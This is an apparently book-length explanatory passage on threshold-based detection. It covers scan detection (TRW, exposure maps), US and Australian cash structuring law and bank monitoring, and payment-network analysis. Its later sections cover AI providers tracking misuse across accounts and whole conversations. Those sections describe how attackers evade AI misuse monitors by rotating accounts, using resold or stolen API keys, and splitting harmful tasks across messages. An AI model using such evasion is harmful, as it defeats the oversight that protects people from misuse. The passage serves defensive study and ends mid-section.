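TRW assumes that innocent users rarely fail to connect. That was reasonable at laboratories with stable servers, but it is less so on a network of laptops that people close and carry away. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) tested TRW in both settings.

The first network was part of a university where people could run any software they liked. It had only 156 addresses, but nearly 480,000 outside computers tried to connect to it in two weeks. To find false alarms, Alsaleh and van Oorschot listed every service that had been available at any time during the recording. If a source had only tried to reach services on the list, it was almost certainly not guessing. With its usual success rates and error targets, TRW flagged 5,071 sources as scanners, but 2,383 of them (47%) had only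 tried to reach services on the list. Their connections typically failed because somebody had switched off or disconnected the computer that offered the service.

Adjusting TRW did not help much. Assuming that innocent users succeed only 60% of the time cut the number of flagged sources by more than half, but 50% of the flagged sources were still innocent. Across ten combinations of settings, the innocent share ranged from 19% to 50%, and the lowest figure came from a version that flagged only 57 sources. These percentages are minimum estimates because the method can't identify every false alarm.

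The second network was at another university, and most of its users could not install software. The same strict count put the innocent share there below 1% with every combination. A looser count, which also included sources that had failed to reach at least one real service, put the share at 24% with one combination.

Giving the detector more information about the network worked better than changing its settings. Alsaleh and van Oorschot added a table of services that had recently answered, and made TRW ignore failed attempts to reach them. After the table had time to fill, this removed an average of 77% of the false alarms on the first network. The table never held more than 3,000 entries. But about 16% of the flagged sources were still innocent. Also, if a service closes for good, the detector will ignore scanners' attempts to reach it until its entry expires.

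The study also showed that TRW depended on time in practice. In the original design, a source's ratio lasted until the verdict, but the version in Bro deleted ratios and verdicts after a while to save memory. Without deletion, TRW needed more than a gigabyte of memory for this small network. With deletion, about a third of the sources on the scanner list also appeared on the innocent list, and many moved between the two several times. For their main experiments, the researchers made verdicts permanent and kept undecided ratios for longer, but more than 80% of the outside computers still never did enough for TRW to classify them. As with Zeek's Simple Scan, a scanner could go slowly enough that TRW deleted its record between probes.

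## Cash structuring: the reporting threshold, the law and bank monitoring

A port scanner rarely knows how long a network's detector keeps its records. Bank customers in the United States can look up the equivalent details, because the government publishes both the threshold for reporting cash and the period over which banks add it up. This makes it simple to split a large sum to stay under the threshold, a problem lawmakers and regulators have been dealing with for about forty years. They lengthened the period once, but since then they have relied mainly on making evasion a crime and asking banks to report suspicious transactions as well as large ones.

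### A public threshold and a one-day window

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 called for reports that would be highly useful to investigators and left the details to the Treasury. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and had not adjusted it for inflation since. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023.

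A bank must file a currency transaction report when the cash one person brings in, or the cash they take out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Each total covers all of the bank's branches and cash machines, and includes every transaction the bank knows the person made or had someone else make for them. The report gives the names, addresses and taxpayer numbers of the people involved.

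FinCEN's leaflet for customers explains that the law does not forbid large cash transactions and that banks must report them whatever their purpose, so a report does not accuse the customer of wrongdoing. GAO found that about 60% of the reports over ten years included a business, and banks often file them on grocery stores and gas stations. Like the flow records that network defenders store, most of the reports cover innocent activity, and investigators search them only when they need to.

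The Treasury introduced the daily total in 1987, fifteen years after the threshold, to deal with people splitting their transactions. That lengthened the window from one transaction to one day. The man in FinCEN's leaflet who deposits his truck money in two halves on the same day still reaches the threshold if the bank connects the deposits. But the total resets every business day. Another person in the leaflet needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business, so she cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday, and neither day's total reaches the threshold.

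A longer window would have caught her, along with many ordinary businesses. A café that banks $2,000 in cash six days a week never comes near the daily threshold, but its weekly total is $12,000, so a weekly rule with the same threshold would trigger a report every week. Raising the threshold to spare the café would give everyone else more room to split deposits. Network defenders face the same choice when they set the window of a scan detector.

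Totalling cash over more than a day would also require banks to know who made many more small transactions. Of the banks GAO interviewed, some recorded who made every cash transaction, some did so only from $500, and three large ones did not collect this information below $10,000. Investigators told GAO that even with daily totals, large combined reports sometimes lump unrelated transactions together, which makes the money harder to follow. One bank described reports with more than 750 parties.

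The Treasury could hardly have kept the threshold secret. FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 institutions and other filers, and customers who exceed the threshold notice that the bank asks for identification. A published rule also tells honest customers what to expect, but it lets anyone work out in advance whether a deposit will produce a report.

### A crime without a time window

For years it was unclear whether splitting transactions broke any law. According to *Structuring*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, several federal appeals courts held that it did not, which made it harder to prosecute people laundering drug money. Congress responded in October 1986 with a new offence, which took effect in January 1987. The law barred anyone trying to avoid a currency transaction report from making a bank omit the report or file a false one,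 and from structuring a transaction.

Banks then complained that nobody had defined "structure". The Treasury supplied a definition in 1989, which the Office of Regulatory Activities passed on to savings institutions in *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989). A person structures by carrying out cash transactions, alone or with or for others, for the purpose of evading the report, whatever the amounts and however many banks or days are involved. The total does not have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

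The offence depends on the customer's purpose, not on any of the quantities that trigger the report. Someone who spreads deposits over more days to avoid the report may succeed, but still commits the crime. Bank computers cannot measure purpose directly. Congress had made it harder to escape the law by spreading deposits out, but prosecutors had to prove what the customer was trying to do.

Bank monitoring at first lagged behind the law. The 1989 bulletin told institutions that they did not need a separate system to track cash over several days, because a currency transaction report depended on a single day's total. If a bank's employees or existing records gave it reason to suspect structuring, it was to check for transactions it should have reported and alert criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). But the Treasury warned that if a bank suspected that a customer's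 transactions came to more than $10,000 and deliberately asked no questions, the law would treat it as having known.

The penalties applied to people who broke the rules "willfully", and some defendants soon argued that this covered only those who knew that structuring was illegal. Appeals courts rejected the argument until 1993, when one accepted that ignorance of the law could be a defence. In 1994, a sharply divided Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, holding that the government had to prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful. Proof that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report was not enough.

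Most courts had not required evidence of what defendants knew about the law, so investigators had generally not gathered it. Without that evidence, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision. The ruling also applied to past convictions, so people already convicted began asking judges to overturn the verdicts.

Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring with effect from 23 September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. Somebody who has never heard of the report still commits no offence, because they can't be trying to avoid it, and neither does a shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it takes in.

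According to FinCEN's leaflet, the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Both double if the structuring involves more than $100,000 in twelve months or accompanies another crime. At this stage the law does keep a running total over a long window. This is workable because a court adds up the money only after a prosecutor has shown what it was for, so the café's yearly takings are never counted.

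### Evasion as evidence

The offence also gave banks a new thing to look for, transactions arranged to avoid the reporting rule. Most people's cash transactions depend on wages, prices or a day's sales, so a series of deposits just under $10,000 suggests avoidance, which the total alone would not. Regular timing can give away a port scanner in the same way.

The Threshold Random Walk offers a way to work out how informative a cash deposit just below the reporting threshold is. If 2% of ordinary cash deposits and 60% of structured ones fall just below the threshold, a structured deposit is thirty times as likely as an ordinary one to fall there.

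How strongly a deposit just below the threshold suggests structuring depends on how rare structuring is. Suppose that a bank has 100,000 cash customers, that one in 1,000 is structuring, and that each customer makes one deposit. About 60 of the 100 structurers will deposit an amount just below the threshold, and so will about 2,000 of the other 99,900 customers. If the bank reported all of them, about 97% of its reports would name customers who weren't structuring.

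An innocent customer's second deposit usually isn't independent of the first. If it were, a second deposit of the same kind would justify multiplying by thirty again, which would bring the chance of structuring to almost one in two. But a shop that takes in about $9,500 a day will deposit nearly the same amount tomorrow and the day after. Its tenth deposit adds almost no evidence to the first, although a detector that kept multiplying would soon put the chance of structuring close to 100%.

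*Appendix G* of the FFIEC manual, which federal examiners use to check banks' controls, supports the same conclusion. It gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. Under this guidance, the bank should not assume that the deposits are structuring, but it may need to look into the nature of the transactions, the account's history and whatever else it knows about the customer. Even if the bank rules out structuring, it should still check whether the activity is suspicious for another reason.

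Account history helps because the bank can compare a customer's deposits with that customer's own past deposits instead of with the average customer's. The shop's deposits look much the same as they did last year. If a customer's deposits used to vary widely and now all fall just below the same figure, the change needs an explanation. NIDES made the same comparison for computer users.

A customer's income can be as revealing as past deposits. Australia has a similar reporting threshold of A$10,000, and *Reporting structuring*, guidance from AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, describes a customer who makes several large cash transactions at one bank over two days. The bank reviews her earlier transactions and finds that she lives mainly on social security payments. It reports her because of the pattern of the deposits and their mismatch with her income, though a busy restaurant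 could make the same deposits innocently.

The examiners' manual describes how some people turn cash into money orders or cheques before they go to the bank. These documents may have consecutive numbers and the same handwriting even though they appear to come from different places. An ordinary customer would seldom produce that combination by accident, so it can be stronger evidence of structuring than another round of deposits near the threshold.

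American and Australian rules differ in how sure a bank must be of a customer's purpose before it reports structuring. An Australian bank reports when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that avoiding a report was the "sole or dominant purpose" of splitting the cash. An American bank need only suspect, or have reason to suspect, that the customer designed the transactions to evade a report. The lower standard should catch more structuring, but it also flags more people with an innocent explanation, and American authorities have seized lawfully earned money based on deposit patterns.

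### Reports based on suspicion

In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspected crime, which gave the United States a second layer of detection. A bank must now file a suspicious activity report when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they were designed to evade the reporting rules. Other grounds are possible money laundering and activity that makes no sense for that customer and for which the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

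Reaching the $5,000 minimum does not by itself trigger a report, and the transactions do not have to reach it in a single day. A bank can add up transactions over weeks if they seem related, much as Spice grouped the unusual packets it had kept. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the suspicious facts, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

A customer can work out in advance what will trigger a currency transaction report, but not what will trigger a suspicious activity report, which depends on what the bank knows and how its staff interpret it. The two reports also cover each other's weaknesses. Keeping each day's total below $10,000 prevents a currency transaction report, but doing so repeatedly creates the pattern that suspicious activity reports are meant to flag. Kang and colleagues paired two scan detectors for the same reason.

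Regulators took some time to state plainly that this second layer required banks to look across several days. In 2005 an institution asked FinCEN how hard it had to look for structuring when no single day required a report, and when it should begin monitoring over multiple days. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) answered that a bank does not add up deposits from different business days for the currency transaction report, but that such deposits are still structuring if the customer intended to avoid the report. It also said that a bank's controls should be able to detect both same-day and multi-day splitting, which went well beyond the 1989 bulletin.

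FinCEN told the institution to match its monitoring to its own risk, considering its products, locations and customers, but did not specify a number of days or a dollar amount. It added that monitoring "cannot be 'one size fits all'". If FinCEN had published a seven-day rule, people structuring cash could have spread their transactions over eight days. When each bank chooses its own settings and keeps them private, customers don't know what limits to stay under.

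The disadvantage is that banks can't be sure they have done enough. An examiner may look back at a missed case and decide that the monitoring was too weak, whereas an unnecessary report takes little more than staff time, so a cautious bank has a reason to file when in doubt. When banks do this, investigators have more reports about innocent customers to search through.

### What the reports have achieved

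FinCEN's annual summaries show how often banks and other institutions suspect structuring. The fiscal 2022 figures come from FinCEN (2023), except for the total, which comes from the 2025 summary. The fiscal 2023 figures come from FinCEN (2024). The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | All suspicious activity reports | Reports citing structuring | Share citing structuring |
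|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 1.50 million | 35% |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 1.32 million | 29% |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 1.25 million | 26% |

Reports of structuring fell by about a sixth in three years while the total number of reports rose. FinCEN doesn't explain why in its summaries. People may be structuring less or using less cash, or banks may be choosing other categories, since one report can cite several kinds of activity.

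These are counts of suspicions, and FinCEN can't calculate recall from them without knowing how much structuring escaped notice. It also can't calculate the false-alarm rate, because it would need to know how many of the reported customers were innocent, and investigators never look closely at most of them. Network researchers could at least run their own scans and count how many the detector found.

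In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Suspicious activity reports accounted for 89.3% of those investigations, and currency transaction reports, which cover large cash transactions, accounted for 9.2%. So about one in ten of all investigations opened that year began with a suspicious activity report, and about one in a hundred with a currency transaction report.

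The difference is even greater per report, because institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports that year, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports. By that measure, a suspicious activity report was roughly forty times as likely as a currency transaction report to start an IRS investigation. The estimate is crude, since an investigation may begin with a report from an earlier year, and suspicious activity reports also cover fraud and other crimes unrelated to structuring. Still, it suggests that human judgement adds a great deal to a simple threshold.

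Investigators use both kinds of report more often to support a case than to start one. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* lists 2.2 million searches by the agency for suspicious activity reports and 1.0 million for currency transaction reports. The agency checked the data in 94% of its cases. Even when the transaction was ordinary, a currency transaction report may help by revealing an unknown account or showing that a suspect was at a certain branch on a certain day.

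Some of the official figures are weaker evidence of the reports' usefulness than they seem. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, the main subject appeared in at least one report. But institutions file more than 26 million reports of the two main kinds a year, so many people who handle a lot of money will appear in one whether or not it helped catch them. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, but GAO had earlier judged FinCEN's surveys of this kind unreliable.

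GAO's own evidence on how useful the reports are is mixed. It surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to currency transaction reports, and 60% replied. From the replies, it estimated that nearly all the agencies used the reports and considered them important. But from 2014 to 2023, agencies used FinCEN's search system to open only about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million reports that institutions filed in those years.

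A report that nobody opens may still be useful, because nobody knows in advance which customer will later matter. The threshold may also help because it gives criminals a reason to split large deposits, which banks can notice. But somebody has to prepare every report. Banks can exempt some business customers with routine cash needs, but larger banks told GAO that they seldom did so because arranging an exemption took more time and carried more legal risk than filing.

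### Two banks that were not looking

The most expensive failures can have simpler causes than customers splitting deposits to stay below the threshold. Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed to file more than 53,000 threshold reports on time for cash that customers paid into its deposit machines between 2012 and 2015. Each deposit was A$10,000 or more, so customers did not need to split their cash to avoid a report. The bank said a coding error had stopped its reporting system from picking up the deposits.

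Over roughly the same three years, the bank's second layer, automated monitoring for suspicious patterns, did not work as intended on more than 770,000 accounts. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty. Threshold reports and pattern monitoring are supposed to compensate for each other, but they can't if software faults disable both.

TD Bank's monitoring failures resulted as much from choice as from error. From January 2018 to April 2024, the Canadian bank's American arm left about 92% of its transaction volume, worth some $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring, including domestic electronic transfers and most cheques. FinCEN penalised it on 10 October 2024, in a fiscal year when FinCEN's penalties totalled more than $1.3 billion across three cases. The bank also pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

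High recall on the transactions a monitor checks is of little use if it checks few of them. If suspicious money had been spread evenly over TD Bank's transactions, even a perfect detector would have caught only 8% of it. The share for structuring was probably different, because the unmonitored transactions were largely transfers and cheques, not cash. The lack of monitoring would have mattered most after the cash was deposited, when investigators want to trace where the money went.

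Neither bank's main problem was the length of its detector's window. Before adjusting a window or a threshold, a defender has to confirm that the events reach the detector. Published recall figures can't show whether events are missing, because researchers calculate them on data that the detector has received.

### The rules in late 2026

The threshold is still $10,000 as of late 2026, but regulators have become more cautious about treating amounts near it as suspicious. In October 2025, FinCEN and four federal banking regulators published joint guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Under this guidance, an institution does not have to file a suspicious activity report just because a customer's transactions are at or near the threshold. It must file only if it at least has reason to suspect evasion.

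The regulators stressed that the guidance did not change the law. It is consistent with the examiners' manual, including the example of two $9,900 deposits, and banks must still try to detect structuring, including over several days. A pattern near the threshold remains a good reason to look at a customer's history. Under the guidance, the bank has no duty to report until something else supports the suspicion.

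Two other answers affect what banks keep track of. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many came to believe that they had to separately review each reported customer. The regulators said this was unnecessary if a bank's ordinary monitoring was reasonably designed to detect further activity. They also confirmed that a bank does not have to record why it decided against filing a report.

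Both answers save work, but the second could make slow structuring harder to spot. If an analyst finds a customer's deposits slightly odd but closes the case without a note, another analyst who reviews the same customer six months later may start from nothing, like a CUSUM score after a reset. The bank will still have the transactions, but no record of the first analyst's doubts about them. Banks can still keep such notes, and the regulators suggested that a short statement would usually be enough.

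FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, explained the purpose to a House subcommittee in July 2026, saying that the agency did not want institutions spending time and money on reports of little or no value to law enforcement (*Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*, Gacki, 2026). FinCEN had also proposed a rule in April that would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness instead of by technical compliance. The figures above do not yet show the effect of the October guidance on structuring reports, because fiscal 2025 ended nine days before the regulators published it.

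Pressure to raise the threshold itself has grown. At the same hearing, lawmakers from both parties urged Gacki to raise it, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. Gacki replied that the Treasury's leaders were discussing an increase, though the April proposal did not include one. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and require further updates every five years. The committee reported the bill to the full House in March, according to *Bank Secrecy Act*, govinfo's index of congressional business. In the Senate, the *STREAMLINE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would also update the threshold.

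GAO calculated that adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A higher threshold, say $30,000, might also make evasion easier to recognise, because fewer ordinary customers deposit sums just under $30,000 than just under $10,000, so each such deposit would be stronger evidence. But people could deposit much larger sums without a report, and would have less need to split them.

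In September 2026, however, FinCEN lowered the reporting threshold for certain money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and money transmitters, in Texas and New Mexico. It required them to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). Applying a low threshold only where the risk seems greatest avoids an excessive number of reports nationwide, but it gives people a reason to take their cash elsewhere.

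The Treasury was also working on threshold increases that would depend on how long a bank had known a customer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). As with comparing customers with their own past, the appeal is that investigators would spend less time on customers such as a restaurant that has banked its takings at the same branch for twenty years. But an account's age is not evidence of what a new deposit is for. As with the connection credits in the worm study, a customer could build up a good record and later turn to crime or let somebody else use the account.

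## Linking activity spread over many addresses, people and accounts

Every running total depends on attributing activity to the right person, and borrowed accounts can prevent that. In the earlier CUSUM example, an offender reached the alarm threshold of 5 after 50 messages. If the same 50 messages came in equal shares from five accounts, each account would score only 1. A longer memory wouldn't help, because the detector already has all 50 messages but splits them between five totals.

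Scan detectors have the same weakness when probes come from many addresses, and so do banks when several people deposit cash for one owner. Defenders can look for links between the addresses, people or accounts. They can also total the evidence by something other than its apparent source.

### Watching the target instead of the source

Whyte, van Oorschot and Kranakis (2006), in *Exposure Maps*, argued that a source address often reveals little about who is behind a scan. An attacker may scan from a hijacked machine and then abandon it, or bounce probes off an innocent computer so that most detectors attribute the scan to that computer. A botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one person's control) of about 65,000 machines could scan a network of that many addresses with one probe per machine, so a detector that counted probes per source would never count more than one. Kang and colleagues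 included source addresses among the resources an attacker must use, and a botnet provides many of them.

Whyte and colleagues therefore built a detector based on what a scanner tries to reach. During a training period, it records every combination of machine and port that answers a request from outside. The resulting list, the exposure map, shows which services the network offers to outsiders, and an administrator can check it against the network's security policy for unauthorised services. After training, the detector records any attempt to reach a combination outside the map as a scan, even if the source never sends another packet. It keeps no running score for each source, so a scanner gains nothing by waiting or switching addresses.

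They tried this on two weeks of traffic from a university laboratory with 62 addresses. The map held only 11 of roughly 8 million possible combinations of machine and port, so it took almost no memory. The detector recorded 776,074 attempts outside the map, or about 55,000 a day, far too many for anyone to read.

The researchers sorted the record with two simple scripts to find the interesting scans. The first looked for sources that had sent similar amounts of traffic to the same ports. It found six machines, all registered to one small network, trying the same eight ports on every computer in the laboratory. The second looked for single sources with long gaps between probes, and found a slow scan for a remote-access program.

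Both scripts relied on source addresses. If each machine in a botnet had probed once, the detector would have recorded every probe, but neither script could have linked them. Exposure maps make it easy to notice a probe from an unknown source, but linking it to other probes is still difficult.

A defender can sometimes act without that link, because the activity can show what to inspect even when it doesn't show who is responsible. A sudden rise in probes for one port may mean that attackers have learned of a flaw in the service behind it, so an administrator can check that the service has the latest patches. If a machine starts answering on a port outside the map, someone may have installed a back door on it.

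The method does not record a scan that tries only services the network actually offers. Whyte and colleagues thought such a scan unlikely because a scanner would almost certainly try other machines too. They regarded a visitor who went straight to the right server as an attacker, not a scanner. The defender still gets no warning of that visitor, even if the definition is fair. The map also needs updating whenever a legitimate service changes, and the researchers did not report a false-alarm rate.

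Scanners can spread their probes over many targets as well as many sources, and a firewall that sees only a few of the probes would need a very long memory to notice the scan. In *Feasibility of Detecting TCP-SYN Scanning at a Backbone router*, Shah, Bohacek and Broido proposed detecting scans at the large routers that carry traffic between networks, where more of a scan passes through. They studied two hours of traffic from May 2003 on a link between Seattle and San Jose, with 38.8 million connections. The detector had to track at most a few thousand sources at once. A detector that sees more of a scan can therefore notice it with a shorter memory. But this detector still counts by source and assumes that few packets carry false addresses.

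### What an identity check tells a bank

In the United States, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the rules that followed in 2003 require banks to verify each new customer's identity. A 2015 European Union directive imposes similar duties. These "know your customer" rules help a bank combine deposits that one person makes at different branches. They also make it harder to spread activity over many identities, because a person has only one legal identity but can get a new internet address in moments.

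People who want more identities have to use other people's. *Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, defines smurfing in its glossary as breaking up illicit money into small amounts that are easy to hide among other small transactions. The word often refers to several people making deposits for one owner. The glossary also describes money mules, who receive illegal profits and pass them on for somebody else, sometimes without realising it.

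Depositing cash for somebody else is still structuring if the purpose is to avoid a report. But each depositor may have a genuine name, address and passport, so the bank can correctly identify them without learning whose money they are carrying.

### Following money from account to account

The owner usually wants the money back, and collecting it can expose the group. Deposits by ten strangers may look unrelated until all ten send money to the same account. If an analyst draws each account as a point and each payment as a line, the lines converge on the owner's account, a pattern investigators call fan-in. This pattern can appear even when no deposit looks unusual. If the accounts are at different banks, each bank sees only part of the network and may miss the pattern.

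Aurora tested how much it would help detectors to see payments from more institutions and countries. The team created artificial payment data with laundering networks hidden in it, covering more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, according to a later summary, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The team then gave detectors the payments of one institution, one country or all six countries. Ordinary monitoring rules within single institutions found at most 25% of the launderers. The best detector, a graph neural network with data from all six countries, found about 80%. This type of model learns from the pattern of payments around an account as well as from the account itself.

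The wider view accounts for only part of that improvement, because machine-learning models given a single institution's payments already found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. A fairer comparison is of false alarms, which most models trained on known cases cut by about 40% relative to the rules when given one institution's payments, and by about 75% when given a whole country's.

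Pooling payments also means sharing the records of many innocent people. The BIS Innovation Hub therefore repeated the test with identities encrypted and random noise added to the transaction details. Recall was about 75% with all six countries' data in one system, and about 60% when each country analysed only its own data. The team had hoped to encrypt everything in a form that computers could still analyse, but the encrypted data was too large to process.

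*Project Hertha*, a newer project by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, found a much smaller benefit. It used 308 million artificial transactions from 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks, and compared what the banks could find by themselves with what the payment system connecting them could find. The detector flagged the same share of accounts in each case, so finding more illicit accounts also meant flagging fewer innocent ones. The table gives the share of illicit accounts found.

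| Who analysed the data | All schemes | Kinds of scheme seen in training | New kinds of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks with the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

With the payment system's help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts. This gain is smaller than Aurora's partly because Hertha's banks already used machine learning, while Aurora's best-known figures compare its models with simple rules. Hertha's gain was 26% for new kinds of scheme, and detection accuracy doubled for some schemes that used many accounts at different banks. The payment system helped much less with schemes that mixed cash and other kinds of payment, so it may be of limited use against smurfing until the cash has been deposited and starts to move.

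Hertha's payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and coded identifiers instead of names for the sender and receiver. It still found nearly as many illicit accounts as the banks, which knew far more about their customers. The pattern of payments between accounts can be almost as informative as the account holders' identities.

The detector needed examples to recognise those patterns. With the payment system's data, models trained on confirmed cases found 39% of illicit accounts, whereas models that only looked for anything unusual found 6%. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were mistaken. Flagging enough accounts to find 51% of all illicit ones raised that share to 73%.

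Both projects used artificial crimes that experts helped design, so the results may not hold for launderers who behave differently. A July 2025 update to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page announced a second phase that would include trials in real-world conditions.

### Several accounts at an AI provider

AI providers would need similar links to follow someone who uses several accounts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that uses information from each user's earlier conversations, and assumed that the provider could trace all of a user's conversations to one stable account. They acknowledged that a determined attacker could rotate among accounts, but argued that the attacker would have to keep setting up new ones, perhaps with a different payment method or proof of identity each time, and that the switching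 might look unusual to a provider that can see its whole platform.

Brown and colleagues also suggested that providers could one day use banks' customer checks to identify who is behind an account, and might want to make disposable accounts harder to get. These arguments are reasonable, but Brown and colleagues did not test them. Nor did they estimate what an extra account costs an attacker or how often a provider would notice an attacker switching accounts. The case for monitoring by account depends heavily on both.

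Following a trail is also harder for an AI provider than for a bank. Launderers usually have to bring the money back together, and the transfers leave a record. Someone who has split a harmful task among several accounts can combine the answers on their own computer. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that the harmful result may then exist only in the attacker's possession, where the provider can't inspect it. Port scanners can also combine their results privately.

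The provider is left with evidence about how people pay, sign in and connect. Isak and Dressman name four signals that should be harder for an attacker to vary between accounts than a user ID: payment instruments, device fingerprints (technical details that can identify a computer or phone), authentication tokens (digital passes that show a user has signed in) and internet addresses. They left all four for future study because their tests assumed an attacker would stay with one user ID.

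Testing these signals matters because even rare coincidences produce many false links among a large number of accounts. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some signal. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the provider would expect about 500,000 false links. If it required a match on two independent signals of the same quality, it would expect less than one. But the signals often aren't independent. A family may share a computer, an internet connection and a bank card, and a company may pay for hundreds of employees' accounts with a single card.

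False links can also make innocent use trigger an alarm. With decay, the nurse's score in the earlier example levelled off at 0.5. If 200 such nurses shared a hospital's internet address and the monitor added their scores, the total would be 100, far above a threshold of 5 meant for one person. A link between accounts is probably a better reason to examine them together than to add up their scores.

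Providers can also track what people ask about instead of who is asking, as exposure maps do for networks. Brown and colleagues describe Clio, a 2024 system that groups similar excerpts from millions of conversations and can reveal coordinated abuse without first linking the accounts. They note that its developers published no figures on how well it detects misuse. Detecting misuse this way is also harder than detecting scans with an exposure map, because a network has millions of combinations of machine and port that no outsider needs to contact, while most subjects attract some innocent questions.

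Providers can sometimes find a group's accounts, as their threat reports show. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved in the espionage campaign described earlier. Brown and colleagues observe that its report did not explain how the attackers had divided their work among those accounts, so readers can't tell whether monitoring each account separately would have been enough to detect the campaign. A February 2025 report from OpenAI described people who used its models at each stage of fraudulent job applications, from cover letters to interview answers. Brown and colleagues argue that OpenAI had to look across many users to recognise the scheme.

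According to Isak and Dressman, more recent threat reports describe malware campaigns in which attackers used several accounts, sessions or models to improve their results. The reports are evidence that linking is possible and that providers need it. Recall can't be calculated from them, because providers don't know how many accounts they missed.

### When the account holder is not the user

Even a correct link between accounts may lead to the wrong person, such as a reseller instead of the attacker. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the attacks' lower cost largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers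 sell unauthorised access to a model's API, the connection through which other software uses the model.

Resale undermines monitoring by account because one account may carry requests from many unrelated buyers, and one buyer's requests may be spread over several accounts. An identity check would identify only the reseller, or whoever lent the reseller their name, much as a bank's check identifies only the money mule. Traffic that covers more subjects and more hours of the day than one person's would might point to a resold account, but any business with a popular product built on the model produces such traffic too. Martin does not report how many attackers buy access this way.

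Attackers can also steal access. The security company Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that can pass requests to different AI providers. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours and targeted databases of the keys that customers use to identify themselves to providers. Someone with a stolen key looks like an established customer, and a ban would affect the victim. A monitor would be more likely to detect the theft if it compared the account's new activity with the account's past activity, as NIDES did.

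Other misuse never reaches the provider. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that capable attackers may deliberately use another provider or an open model. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need an account with any provider. AI providers are much like banks that monitor only their own customers, except that AI providers have no shared payment system where activity across the whole network can be seen.

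These gaps weaken the case for strict identity checks, which also reduce privacy. To make account rotation harder for a few attackers, a provider would have to ask many innocent people for identity documents. It could then connect their legal names with questions about an illness, a debt or a violent partner, and a data breach could expose both. Some people would stop asking such questions, and people without suitable documents would lose access.

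The BIS Innovation Hub reports that banks, worried about penalties, sometimes drop customers to reduce their exposure to financial crime. An AI provider under similar pressure might ban everyone who shared an address or payment card with an offender, including family or colleagues.

Coded identifiers like Hertha's could be less intrusive. An outside organisation could check a person's documents and give the AI provider only a code, which would be the same for every account that person opened. The provider could then link the accounts without learning the person's name, although the outside organisation would still hold it. The code would make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but it wouldn't reveal that somebody else was using that person's accounts.

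## AI monitors that score a whole conversation

Linking accounts helps only if the monitor can recognise harm in the combined messages, which is difficult even when one person sends them all in a single conversation. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot where a certain woman works, which part of town she lives in and when her evening class ends. People share details like these freely, but a stranger who has all three knows where to wait for her. A monitor that judges each message alone would treat all three questions as ordinary, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because innocent people ask them too.

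Filters that judge one message at a time catch some attacks spread over several messages, but usually too late. Yan and colleagues found that, on the largest of their three test collections, five such filters caught 52% to 73% of these attacks and flagged 15% to 22% of innocent conversations.

Three monitors published in 2026 carry information from one message to the next. They differ in how they add up evidence, but their results depend more on what they measure.

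### Drift, disclosures and refusals

Mishra and colleagues call the problem Conversational Risk Accumulation. Their monitor runs alongside the usual message filters and updates three signals after every exchange.

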